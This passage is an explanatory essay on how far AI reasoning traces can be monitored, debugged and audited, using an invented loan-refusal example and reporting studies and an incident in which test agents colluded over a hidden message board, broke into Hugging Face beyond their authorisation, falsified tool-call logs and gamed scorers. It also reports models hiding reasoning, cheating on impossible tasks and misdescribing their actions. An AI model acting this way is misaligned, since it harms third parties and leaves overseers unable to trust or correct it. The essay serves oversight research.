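If Pachocki's figure is right, recurrent depth probably doesn't explain the whole eightfold rise in the time horizon, although minutes of human work and dependent steps are different units. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka goes further. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of his article, he sees no evidence that looping shortened Astra's traces, and thinks they are shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. His explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the necessity argument, because a model that no longer needs to write down its failed attempts leaves a reader less to examine, whatever the cause.

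OpenAI accepts that architecture plays some part. Its research from November 2026 lists "some architectural changes" among the things that improve reasoning without a trace. This is consistent with Astra's system card, which expresses confidence that architectural changes were not specifically responsible for a separate new ability, the model's greater control over what its traces contain.

Pachocki's reassurance also depends on how a looped model stores its vectors. Some looped designs save memory by letting early loops at a new position read vectors that late loops produced at previous positions. A result can then return to the start of the computation without appearing in the text, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer. The model would still have to produce tokens to keep going, but they could be filler. The depth of a single pass is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden reasoning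 such a model could do over a long response.

### Ordinary progress reduces the need to write

A developer could stop using recurrent depth, but it would be much harder to give up the other cause that OpenAI identified, better prediction of text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT ability and control over the trace, both of which could make traces less useful.

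Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Models are pretrained to minimize perplexity, which is 4 if a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a trace, whereas reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace.

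One likely reason is that people often write down results without the working. A textbook might give the answer to an exercise straight after the question, and a model can predict that answer well only if it can recall it or compute it in a single forward pass. Getting better at predicting such text would then partly mean getting better at answering without a chain of thought.

draganover collects evidence for the same relationship and reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT ability of the finished models. Newer models tend to be better at both, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that one causes the other. The post calls on all frontier developers to publish the two figures together, as OpenAI has done.

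OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The company has committed not to reward or penalise traces, but that policy can't prevent this part of the decline, because a model could still need to write down less of its reasoning simply by becoming better at predicting text.

The AI Security Institute's testing also suggests that the change extends beyond one product. In May 2026 the Institute described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode, and it has since tracked them in its tests of unreleased models. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some of these foundations were weakening faster than the Institute had expected. A Chinese news story about their report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives Astra's no-CoT horizon as about 40 minutes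 and the highest among previously tested models as about 6 minutes. These figures differ from those in the system card but show a similar jump. The story also says that Google DeepMind acknowledges a decline in the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon model.

According to 凤凰网科技, the Institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own, but it still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. This is roughly consistent with the necessity argument, for which OpenAI also has direct evidence. It asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming task, choosing problems for which Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that could see both its traces and its actions caught it every time.

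### Compressed traces

METR notes that if a model needs its reasoning trace to interpret a clue, the trace must contain information about the clue, but that information may not be in a form people can understand.

A reasoning trace can include a calculation but leave out the explanation. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a physics question about decaying particles, the model's trace ended with the line "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". This line contains the whole calculation, so a physicist could reconstruct the argument, but most other readers would see only that the model chose option A. The example is not typical, because OpenAI had told the model to alternate capital and small letters, and it seems to have switched to symbols to get around the instruction.

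The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally still follow its raw traces, although more of the phrases have no clear meaning. The Institute expects that more context would explain some of these phrases, such as the names of categories in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, but not all of them. It tested only single exchanges, but has preliminary evidence that Astra may become harder to read later in a long task. An engineer investigating a failure that developed over many steps may therefore find the most important part of the trace the hardest to read.

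Compression also makes it harder to tell a useful abbreviation from leftover text that the model doesn't use.

It may be possible to undo some of this damage with further training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for traces that are informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a trace $C$ and an output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

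where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through compression, and monitorability improved in every case. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

However, a trace can be highly informative about an output without stating what caused it, so a reward for mutual information alone wouldn't distinguish a loan trace that wrongly cites income from one that gives the real reason for the decision. The method also puts training pressure on the trace, so anyone who uses it should check whether causes that were visible before training are still visible afterwards.

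### Why a loan decision gets little protection

The invented loan decision takes one division and one rule, which a loan officer could work through in a minute or two. Without writing anything, Astra can often solve mathematics problems that take a strong student half an hour, so it probably doesn't need a trace to decide the case. The necessity argument therefore gives the applicant almost no assurance that the trace contains the real reason.

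METR makes the same exception to its optimistic conclusion. It gives the example of a model that considers protected characteristics, such as race or sex, when reviewing a résumé. This behaviour, like a preference for certain postcodes, is simple enough that it may leave no sign in the trace.

A longer application wouldn't necessarily make the trace reveal the postcode's influence. Suppose the bank also asks the model to reconcile two years of bank statements, which takes several pages of written calculation. The necessity argument now applies to the calculation, so an engineer has good reason to expect the intermediate totals to appear in the trace. But the model can still take the postcode into account in a single pass when it makes the final decision. A long trace can therefore be accurate for many pages and still omit the factor that decided the case. Whether the postcode has to appear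 in the trace depends on how many steps its influence requires, which may be very few even when the file is long.

The argument would be more useful against a complicated scheme. If a model were steering applicants from one district towards more expensive loans while keeping each decision within the bank's audit limits, it would have to track earlier cases and plan around the checks, which would be much harder without writing out its reasoning.

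METR suggests making simple misbehaviour harder, so that the model can't carry it out without writing down its reasoning. For instance, a model may be able to lie within one pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, the copies have to coordinate their lies. This may work against deliberate deception, but it does little to help the loan applicant. If training has left the model with a habit of citing income when the postcode decided the case, both copies will give the same false reason without coordinating.

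## Using the written reasoning to debug and audit a model

A trace that omits the postcode can still be useful to the people responsible for the loan model, depending on what they need it for. An engineer looking for a fault can work with a fairly unfaithful trace. A monitor, usually a second model that reads the first one's output, needs a more faithful trace because it has to detect misbehaviour across thousands of cases. An auditor needs the most faithful trace because they may have to prove afterwards why the model made a particular decision.

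An engineer needs only a lead from the trace, because an experiment can show whether the lead is wrong. Suppose the application form has 40 fields and the trace identifies the decisive one a quarter of the time. That would be too unreliable for an explanation, but it would be right ten times as often as picking a field at random.

A monitor can't run an experiment on every case, so it needs the traces of bad cases to differ reliably from those of good ones. The traces can still leave a lot out. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace isn't completely faithful, but a monitor can follow it by supplying that fact. They conclude that faithfulness is too strict a requirement for monitoring. However, a monitor couldn't fill in an unwritten habit of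 refusing people from one district, because it wouldn't already have that information.

An applicant who contests a refusal wants to know what decided her own case, and it doesn't help her that the model's traces are accurate on average. The auditor needs a trace that includes the deciding factor in her case, and must also show that the text is what the model wrote at the time of the decision.

### Debugging a refused loan

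In the loan example, the trace gives an income of 1,900 a month as the reason for the refusal. An engineer who can read the trace and rerun the model could investigate like this:

1. Read the trace and note the cause it suggests, which is low income.
2. Turn this into a prediction that could fail. If income decided the case, the model should usually approve the same file with an income of 2,600.
3. Change the income and nothing else.
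4. Run both versions of the file many times.
5. Accept income as the cause only if the decisions change by more than chance would explain. Otherwise, return to step 1 with another suspect.

Guan and colleagues use a similar comparison to find out whether a cue affected a model, sampling 30 responses with the cue and 30 without it. For the loan, let $p_0$ be the share of refusals for the original file and $p_1$ the share for the changed one. The effect of the change and its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, are

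$$E = p_0 - p_1, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{30} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{30}}.$$

Their filter keeps an effect only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. The engineer might get these results:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | |
| Income raised to 2,600 | 21 | 0.10 |
| Postcode changed | 9 | 0.50 |

The standard error is about 0.11 for both changes, so an effect has to exceed 0.22 to be distinguished from noise. The postcode effect is well above that, but the income effect is only 0.10. Income may still have had some influence, since 30 runs can't reliably detect an effect that small. With 300 runs of each version, the same difference would meet the same standard.

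The original trace never mentioned the postcode, so the engineer needs another source for that idea. The other 29 traces of the same file may help, because Zaman and Srivastava found that models mention some hints in only a few of their traces. The engineer can also question the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with follow-up questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" Monitors detected more when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, but gained less from its reply alone. If the engineer asks about postcodes, the model's reasoning about the question is therefore more useful than its reply.

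Without a lead, the engineer might test 20 factors. Even if none mattered, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck, and its effect would look larger than it was. Guan and colleagues had this problem with their own data. In a test of whether a model underperforms on purpose, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run, but the score mostly reflected noise because the model had largely stopped underperforming by then. They now use 60% of the runs to pick out effects that look real and the other 40% to measure them. The engineer could do the same, or retest the most promising factor from scratch.

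A trace helps narrow down which factors to test, which saves runs and makes a chance result less likely. It is still poor proof that the postcode influenced the refusals. The evidence for that is the fall from 24 refusals to 9, which would be just as strong if the trace had been blank.

From the experiment, the engineer can show that the applicant's postcode made a refusal much more likely. The engineer can't show that she would have got the loan with the other postcode, because the model still refused 9 times out of 30 when it was used.

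The file may reveal the district elsewhere, such as in the name of the bank branch, in which case changing only the postcode would understate the district's effect. An implausible combination of postcode and branch could also lead the model to treat the file as suspicious, so it's safer to try several postcodes. After a repair, the engineer should repeat the whole test on new files instead of only checking whether the traces still mention postcodes.

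### Monitors that read the reasoning

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, cite earlier OpenAI research by Baker and colleagues (2025) as showing that traces help to detect reward hacking during training. Their own comparison, from December 2025, is much broader and includes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. To score a monitor, the researchers need to know what the model really did, and they find out in three ways:

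- **Intervention:** They plant a cue in the prompt, as in a hint test. The monitor has to detect its influence.
- **Process:** They choose problems with few possible solutions, such as mathematics problems that require a particular theorem. The monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** They choose tasks where the result gives the behaviour away. If the model passes all the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

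The usual monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, was given the trace alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. It did far better with only the trace than with only the actions and answer, and generally best with everything. In one impossible coding task, a model wrote in its trace that the trick it was considering was "arguably cheating". In another response, the model cheated without any such comment and told the user that it had implemented the fix. The first trace would be much easier for a monitor to assess.

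Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which would be similarly capable and easier to monitor but would use more compute. But OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect a model giving in to a user's opinion. This fits what Du and colleagues found in a similar task, where a cue usually determined the answer before the model wrote its first line.

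### A high score with mostly false alarms

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases that it flags, by its true negative rate (TNR), the share of good cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good cases. One that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

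Suppose the bank runs this last monitor on 100,000 loan decisions, and one in 1,000 is bad.

| Decisions | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 good | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the bank's 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are right. If one decision in ten were bad, two thirds of the alarms would be right, yet the score would still be 0.855. Guan and colleagues chose the score for this property because models misbehave at different rates, and they wanted to compare monitorability without those differences affecting the result. That makes sense for comparing models, but the bank also needs to know how rare bad decisions are before it can decide how to respond to an alarm.

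For half of its alarms to be correct, the bank would have to cut false alarms from 5% of good decisions to about 0.09%. This would greatly change the work of the people who check the alarms, but it would raise the score only from 0.855 to about 0.90.

Serious misbehaviour may well be this rare in practice. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses, about one in 1,600, and in 73 of Sol's. Even if all 34 of Astra's flags were wrong, the monitor would have wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of its responses as serious, far below the 5% in the bank's example. The number of flags doesn't show how many serious cases the monitor missed. The monitor also raised milder flags on 13.6% of Astra's tasks, leaving more than 7,000 to sort through.

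The bank could check its alarms by rerunning only the 5,085 flagged files with a different postcode, instead of all 100,000.

### What monitors could detect in GPT-6 Astra

For Astra's release in September 2026, OpenAI ran its monitorability evaluations again with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. On ordinary tasks, where OpenAI didn't push the model to evade the monitor, Astra compared with the earlier Sol as follows:

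| What the monitor sees besides the prompt | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths |
| Actions and answer only | Higher |
| Full context | Lower at most output lengths |

Monitors that could read the trace still did much better than monitors that saw only actions. The trace-only score fell mostly because Astra's traces are shorter.

The improvement for actions is partly real. In two of the evaluations, Astra was more likely than Sol to mention in its final answer that it had used the planted cue, which is encouraging for outside companies that can't read the raw traces. But in another evaluation, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less well.

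OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Other misbehaviour is much harder to recognise from actions alone. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose, and its written reasoning may contain the only evidence of intent.

The wording of a trace can also mislead a monitor. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its way around the rules as ordinary modularisation (dividing a program into parts), while Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's milder wording consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. A loan model could write that it was "adjusting for local conditions" when it marked down applicants from a particular postcode, and a monitor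 looking for mentions of postcodes would probably miss it.

Monitors also raised false alarms. Some of Sol's honest traces looked suspicious because the model had tried a shortcut and later undone it. In another evaluation, the user approved an action in a later message that the trace-only monitor didn't receive. A monitor with access to the actions can check whether the model kept the shortcut or had permission.

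OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes leave incriminating content out of its trace when instructed to do so.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents working on those found a way to exchange messages through a software store inside OpenAI, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

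Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the incident for METR in August. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, also took part. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

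The traces were most useful for establishing motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers that would pass their tests, yet they then spent days attacking another company. Their actions alone might not explain why. In their traces, agents wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, and they hoped to find out how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, according to an AI classification that the investigators didn't have time to check in detail.

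OpenAI's version of the test didn't have the scorer the agents were worried about, and they could have submitted the answers they had. The traces show what the agents expected, but the investigators needed to know how the test was set up to see that those expectations were wrong.

The traces also contain evidence that agents recognised they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent sent an alert. An action log would show that no alert was sent, but not that a few agents had considered sending one.

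OpenAI discovered the incident through a security alert, not a trace. According to its report, a security tool detected unusual requests to its systems and raised the alert on 19 July. At first, staff had no reason to connect this with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Matching records at the two companies linked the cases. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the break-in, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

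Reading traces afterwards helped OpenAI look for the origins of the behaviour. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the main model. In one training task, an agent gained access to a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and received a reward. Other data suggested that impossible tasks also played a role. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The correlation is strong, but agents may also have spent longer on these tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

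Wijk and colleagues couldn't take the obvious next step of running the same model on the same tasks with one factor changed, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and barred even its own researchers from accessing it. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This supports one possible safeguard, but it doesn't establish why a particular agent joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

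Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

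### What an audit record needs

The Hugging Face investigators had far better access to raw traces than a bank or a loan applicant would normally have, but still had trouble reconstructing events. Their difficulties suggest that an audit record should be complete and tamper-evident, still exist when someone needs it, and match the reasoning to a log of actions.

| Requirement | What the trace supplies for a refused loan | What has to come from elsewhere |
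|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The reasoning the model wrote, possibly without the decisive factor | The application, instructions, model version, settings, decision and letter |
| Integrity | No protection against later changes | A copy that the model can't reach, with a way to detect edits |
| Retention | Nothing unless someone stores it | A storage period that outlasts complaints, and a model that still runs |
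| Matching action logs | The order in which the model wrote its reasoning | Times and independent records of what the system did |

Wijk and colleagues tested how complete their transcripts were by taking 100 messages from the board and looking for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing short stretches, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. Even a record that contains everything the model wrote and did can include an unfaithful trace.

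The integrity of the record was a more unusual problem because the agents tried to falsify it. At least 96 transcripts contained false tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received, or OpenAI was describing other attempts.

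The agents appeared uninterested in falsifying their reasoning. After one false entry, an agent wrote excitedly in its trace that the trick had worked. An auditor who has both the trace and the action log can therefore use each to find errors in the other.

Some agents worried about impersonation and began to sign their messages cryptographically so that other agents could check who had written them. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for this purpose. OpenAI assured the investigators that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no evidence of redaction. A bank could give an auditor stronger evidence that its records were unaltered by storing a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside party at the time of the decision. An edited record would no longer match its stored fingerprint. A match would show the auditor that the explanation hadn't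 changed, though the explanation could still be false.

The message board also shows why retention matters. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store on 6 July, which wiped the earlier messages from the board. OpenAI states in its report that it preserved the old copy's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate these and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In the loan case, if the trace includes an income of 1,900 and the bank corrected the figure to 2,600 that afternoon, only timestamps can show whether the model decided before or after the correction.

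Even if a bank never receives the raw trace, it can keep most of the other records itself. Unlike the trace alone, the original file, the instructions and the exact model version would let it repeat the postcode test months later, as long as the developer still offers that version.

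## What users are shown instead of the raw reasoning

A bank that rents its loan model from a developer can keep only what the developer's service sends back with each decision. Besides the answer, that may be:

- the full trace
- a reasoning summary
- an encrypted trace, which the bank can't read but sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning
- nothing except a count of the reasoning tokens.

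Services often combine these, for example by sending a summary together with an encrypted trace.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how much readers miss when they see only the answer. It ran hint tests on open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can read. When the trace acknowledged a misleading hint's influence, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. The answer acknowledged the influence when the trace did not in only 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither text acknowledged it, so seeing the full trace wouldn't have helped.

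### What each developer shows

OpenAI has hidden raw traces since it released its first reasoning models in September 2024. ChatGPT showed its users a summary, while programmers using OpenAI's API (the interface for other companies' software) paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't see at all (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Willison, who builds software on language models, called this a big step backwards. OpenAI now offers summaries through the API too, but customers have to request them and may first have to verify their organisation.

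Anthropic has become less open with its models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. An older guide, Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, said that in the rare cases where customers needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, they should contact the sales team. The current guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. None of its display settings returns the raw trace. On the newer models, customers get an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning unless they ask for a summary. Anthropic recommends the empty field for applications that don't display reasoning, because the answer then starts to arrive sooner.

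Developers of open-weight models tend to show all of the raw reasoning. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reports that the APIs for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the reasoning text in a separate field. A bank that chose one of these models could save the raw trace of every decision.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also produce a readable trace, but in August 2025 OpenAI advised companies building on them not to show it to end users. It warned that the trace might contain harmful content or reveal the company's own instructions to the model, and recommended showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content. If the bank had instructed its model to mark down certain postcodes, the raw trace might reveal this to the loan officer. Following OpenAI's advice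 would hide the instruction from her, even though a refused applicant would want to know about it.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning traces with summaries in AI Studio, its website for trying out its models. VentureBeat reported a fierce backlash from developers who had used the traces to find faults. One wrote that they could no longer accurately diagnose any issues. Another said they had to guess why the model had failed and got stuck in repetitive attempts to fix the problem. A third said the traces had helped enormously in tuning agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

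In a forum thread that users had titled *Massive Regression*, Google first conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, later replied that the API had not returned raw reasoning for months, so the new summaries gave its users more than they had before. He also thought that very few people read the reasoning in the consumer app. He called restoring the raw traces in AI Studio "something we can explore", and could imagine them becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models took on more complex work.

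Kilpatrick called the summary "purely cosmetic" because Gemini still reasoned with its full thoughts and the summary came afterwards. That is a fair answer to users who thought the change had made the model worse. But users who wanted to know why a prompt had failed had still lost evidence, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

Kambhampati, whose work on "intermediate tokens" challenges the idea that traces have a reliable meaning, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text. He said DeepSeek R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He expected users to find summaries easier to understand, but questioned how well they reflect what the model did. The developers' complaints are anecdotal, and nobody in the thread measured how much longer their repairs took. But a developer looking for a lead doesn't have to understand all 30 pages.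 Searching for the name of a missing file might be enough, and a summary may omit it.

In the same reply, Kilpatrick announced "thought signatures", which let customers pass an encrypted version of Gemini's reasoning back to Google during a conversation. This arrangement lasted, and by July 2026 the APIs of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all returned reasoning as encrypted text, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026).

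### How a summary can change a trace

A summary can leave out the decisive part of a faithful trace. Suppose the loan model writes "Postcode on high-default list, mark down. Income borderline. Decline." The summary might read "I weighed the applicant's income against other risk factors and decided to decline." Nothing in the summary is false, but the loan officer can't learn from it that the postcode mattered.

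A summary can also make an unfaithful trace more convincing. Suppose the model declined a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its trace reads "Repayments 34% of income. Limit is 36%, so this passes? Income too low anyway. Decline." An engineer who read this would notice the contradiction and investigate. The summary "I compared the repayments with her income and found the income too low" leaves out the contradiction, so an engineer who read only the summary would have no reason to look further.

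Panfilov and colleagues made a rare comparison of commercial summaries with the hidden traces behind them. They recovered traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on competition mathematics problems. They had no originals to check these against, so they kept only traces whose length was within 5% of the developer's token count. They then read the remaining 18 traces from Opus and 15 from Sol alongside their summaries. On a separate set of programming problems, Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries.

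In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model gave its answer before deriving it. Eight of the nine summaries also gave the answer first. In the ninth, the trace read "Let me verify by computing" where the summary read "Let me set up coordinates", and the same calculation followed in both. Opus was checking an answer it already had, but a user reading the summary would have thought it was working the answer out.

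In another problem, Opus half-remembered the area of a region and put a question mark after it, then dropped the guess and calculated the correct area, $507\sqrt{3}$. The summary first gave the area as 225, without any sign of doubt, and two sentences later as $507\sqrt{3}$, so a reader couldn't tell that 225 was a discarded guess. Another summary covered only the format of the answer, not the mathematics.

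Panfilov and colleagues think such errors are to be expected when a weaker model summarises a stronger model's reasoning. The sample is too small to estimate how often they happen, and most of the summaries kept the answer and derivation in their original order. But the errors matter for debugging, because an answer that comes before its derivation suggests that the derivation may not have produced it, and an engineer can use a question mark to see which number to check.

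People may also trust a short account as much as a long one. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared people who saw an AI's advice with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In one phase, the researchers told participants that they knew something relevant that the AI didn't. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The study didn't test summaries from commercial models, but it suggests that users wouldn't become more sceptical just because the reasoning they saw was shorter.

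*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues of how well readers could predict whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit of adding a summary or a trace varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether they could see the prompt. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should state which text they examined and what access they had. A monitor that performs well on raw traces may not perform as well on the summaries users receive.

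### Summaries that never arrive

In tests of GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the API didn't consistently return reasoning summaries, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI published this finding in Astra's system card in September 2026. The Institute had intended to use summaries to monitor models' reasoning during its cyber evaluations, and warned that such gaps could undermine this kind of monitoring if they also occurred in ordinary use. Missing summaries affect outsiders such as the Institute, but not OpenAI's own monitors, which read the raw trace.

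OpenAI's customers had run into missing summaries before. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf said o3's missing summaries were known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when a request gave the model tools. OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3. o3 and Astra may omit summaries for different reasons, but in both cases summaries went missing when the models were doing more than answering a question, which is also when a customer has the most actions to explain.

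Astra's traces are sometimes empty or nearly empty, which leaves nothing to summarise. A missing summary therefore doesn't always mean that the service lost something. The bank can check the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports with each response. If the model used 5,000 reasoning tokens and no summary arrived, the model did reasoning that the bank wasn't shown.

The losses add up. Among the refusals that a postcode decided, let $m$ be the share whose trace mentions the postcode, $k$ the share of those mentions that a summary would keep, and $v$ the share of summaries that arrive. If summaries go missing at random, the loan officer learns about the postcode in a share

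$$m \times k \times v$$

of these cases. With invented values of 60% for $m$ and 70% for $k$, she would learn about it in 42% of cases if every summary arrived. If 80% of the summaries were missing, she would learn about it in about 8%.

### Asking the model why

A loan officer who has no summary of the model's reasoning, or doesn't trust it, can ask the model why it refused a loan. The reply can be wrong even about what the model did. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 described actions it had not taken. One hypothesis was that o3 no longer had access to its earlier reasoning when users asked about it.

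OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* supports the premise, explaining that o3's reasoning tokens are discarded after each turn. If the loan model worked this way, it would still have the application and its own letter when the officer asked her question, but not the reasoning that came between them. It would have to infer its reasons from the same documents she has. This could explain why the model's account is wrong, but not why it gives one instead of replying that it no longer has a record.

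Newer systems differ in what they keep:

| Model | Is earlier reasoning available in a later turn? |
|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | No |
| gpt-oss | Not after a final answer, but it stays available during a series of tool calls |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Only if the request includes tools |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, and the customer has to send it back in full |
| GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, if the customer sends back the encrypted text |

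The details for DeepSeek and Kimi come from *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust*, and those for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models come from Panfilov and colleagues. Whether a model can consult its earlier reasoning also depends on the customer's software. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, customers who use Claude through Amazon strictly need to return earlier reasoning only when the model is using tools. Two banks could therefore use the same model and ask the same follow-up question, but the model could consult its earlier reasoning only for the bank whose software had returned it.

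OpenAI also has a setting that controls how much of the available reasoning a supported model reuses. An engineer could ask the loan model the same question with and without its earlier reasoning, then check both replies against the results of the postcode test. If the replies were equally inaccurate, the missing reasoning probably wasn't the main problem.

Keeping the reasoning can't help with anything the model never wrote down. The AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and often hadn't reasoned about it in their traces. Similarly, if a loan model relied on a postcode but didn't write that down, rereading its trace would only give it the income explanation again.

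The officer is also worse off than the developer because she gets only the model's reply, not its reasoning about her question. For OpenAI's monitors, the reasoning was more useful than the reply. Several recent Claude models may refuse if she asks them to write out their original reasoning, and Anthropic directs customers to the summaries instead. Claude doesn't receive those summaries, so if she asks about a phrase in one, it has to explain words that another model wrote and that it hasn't seen before.

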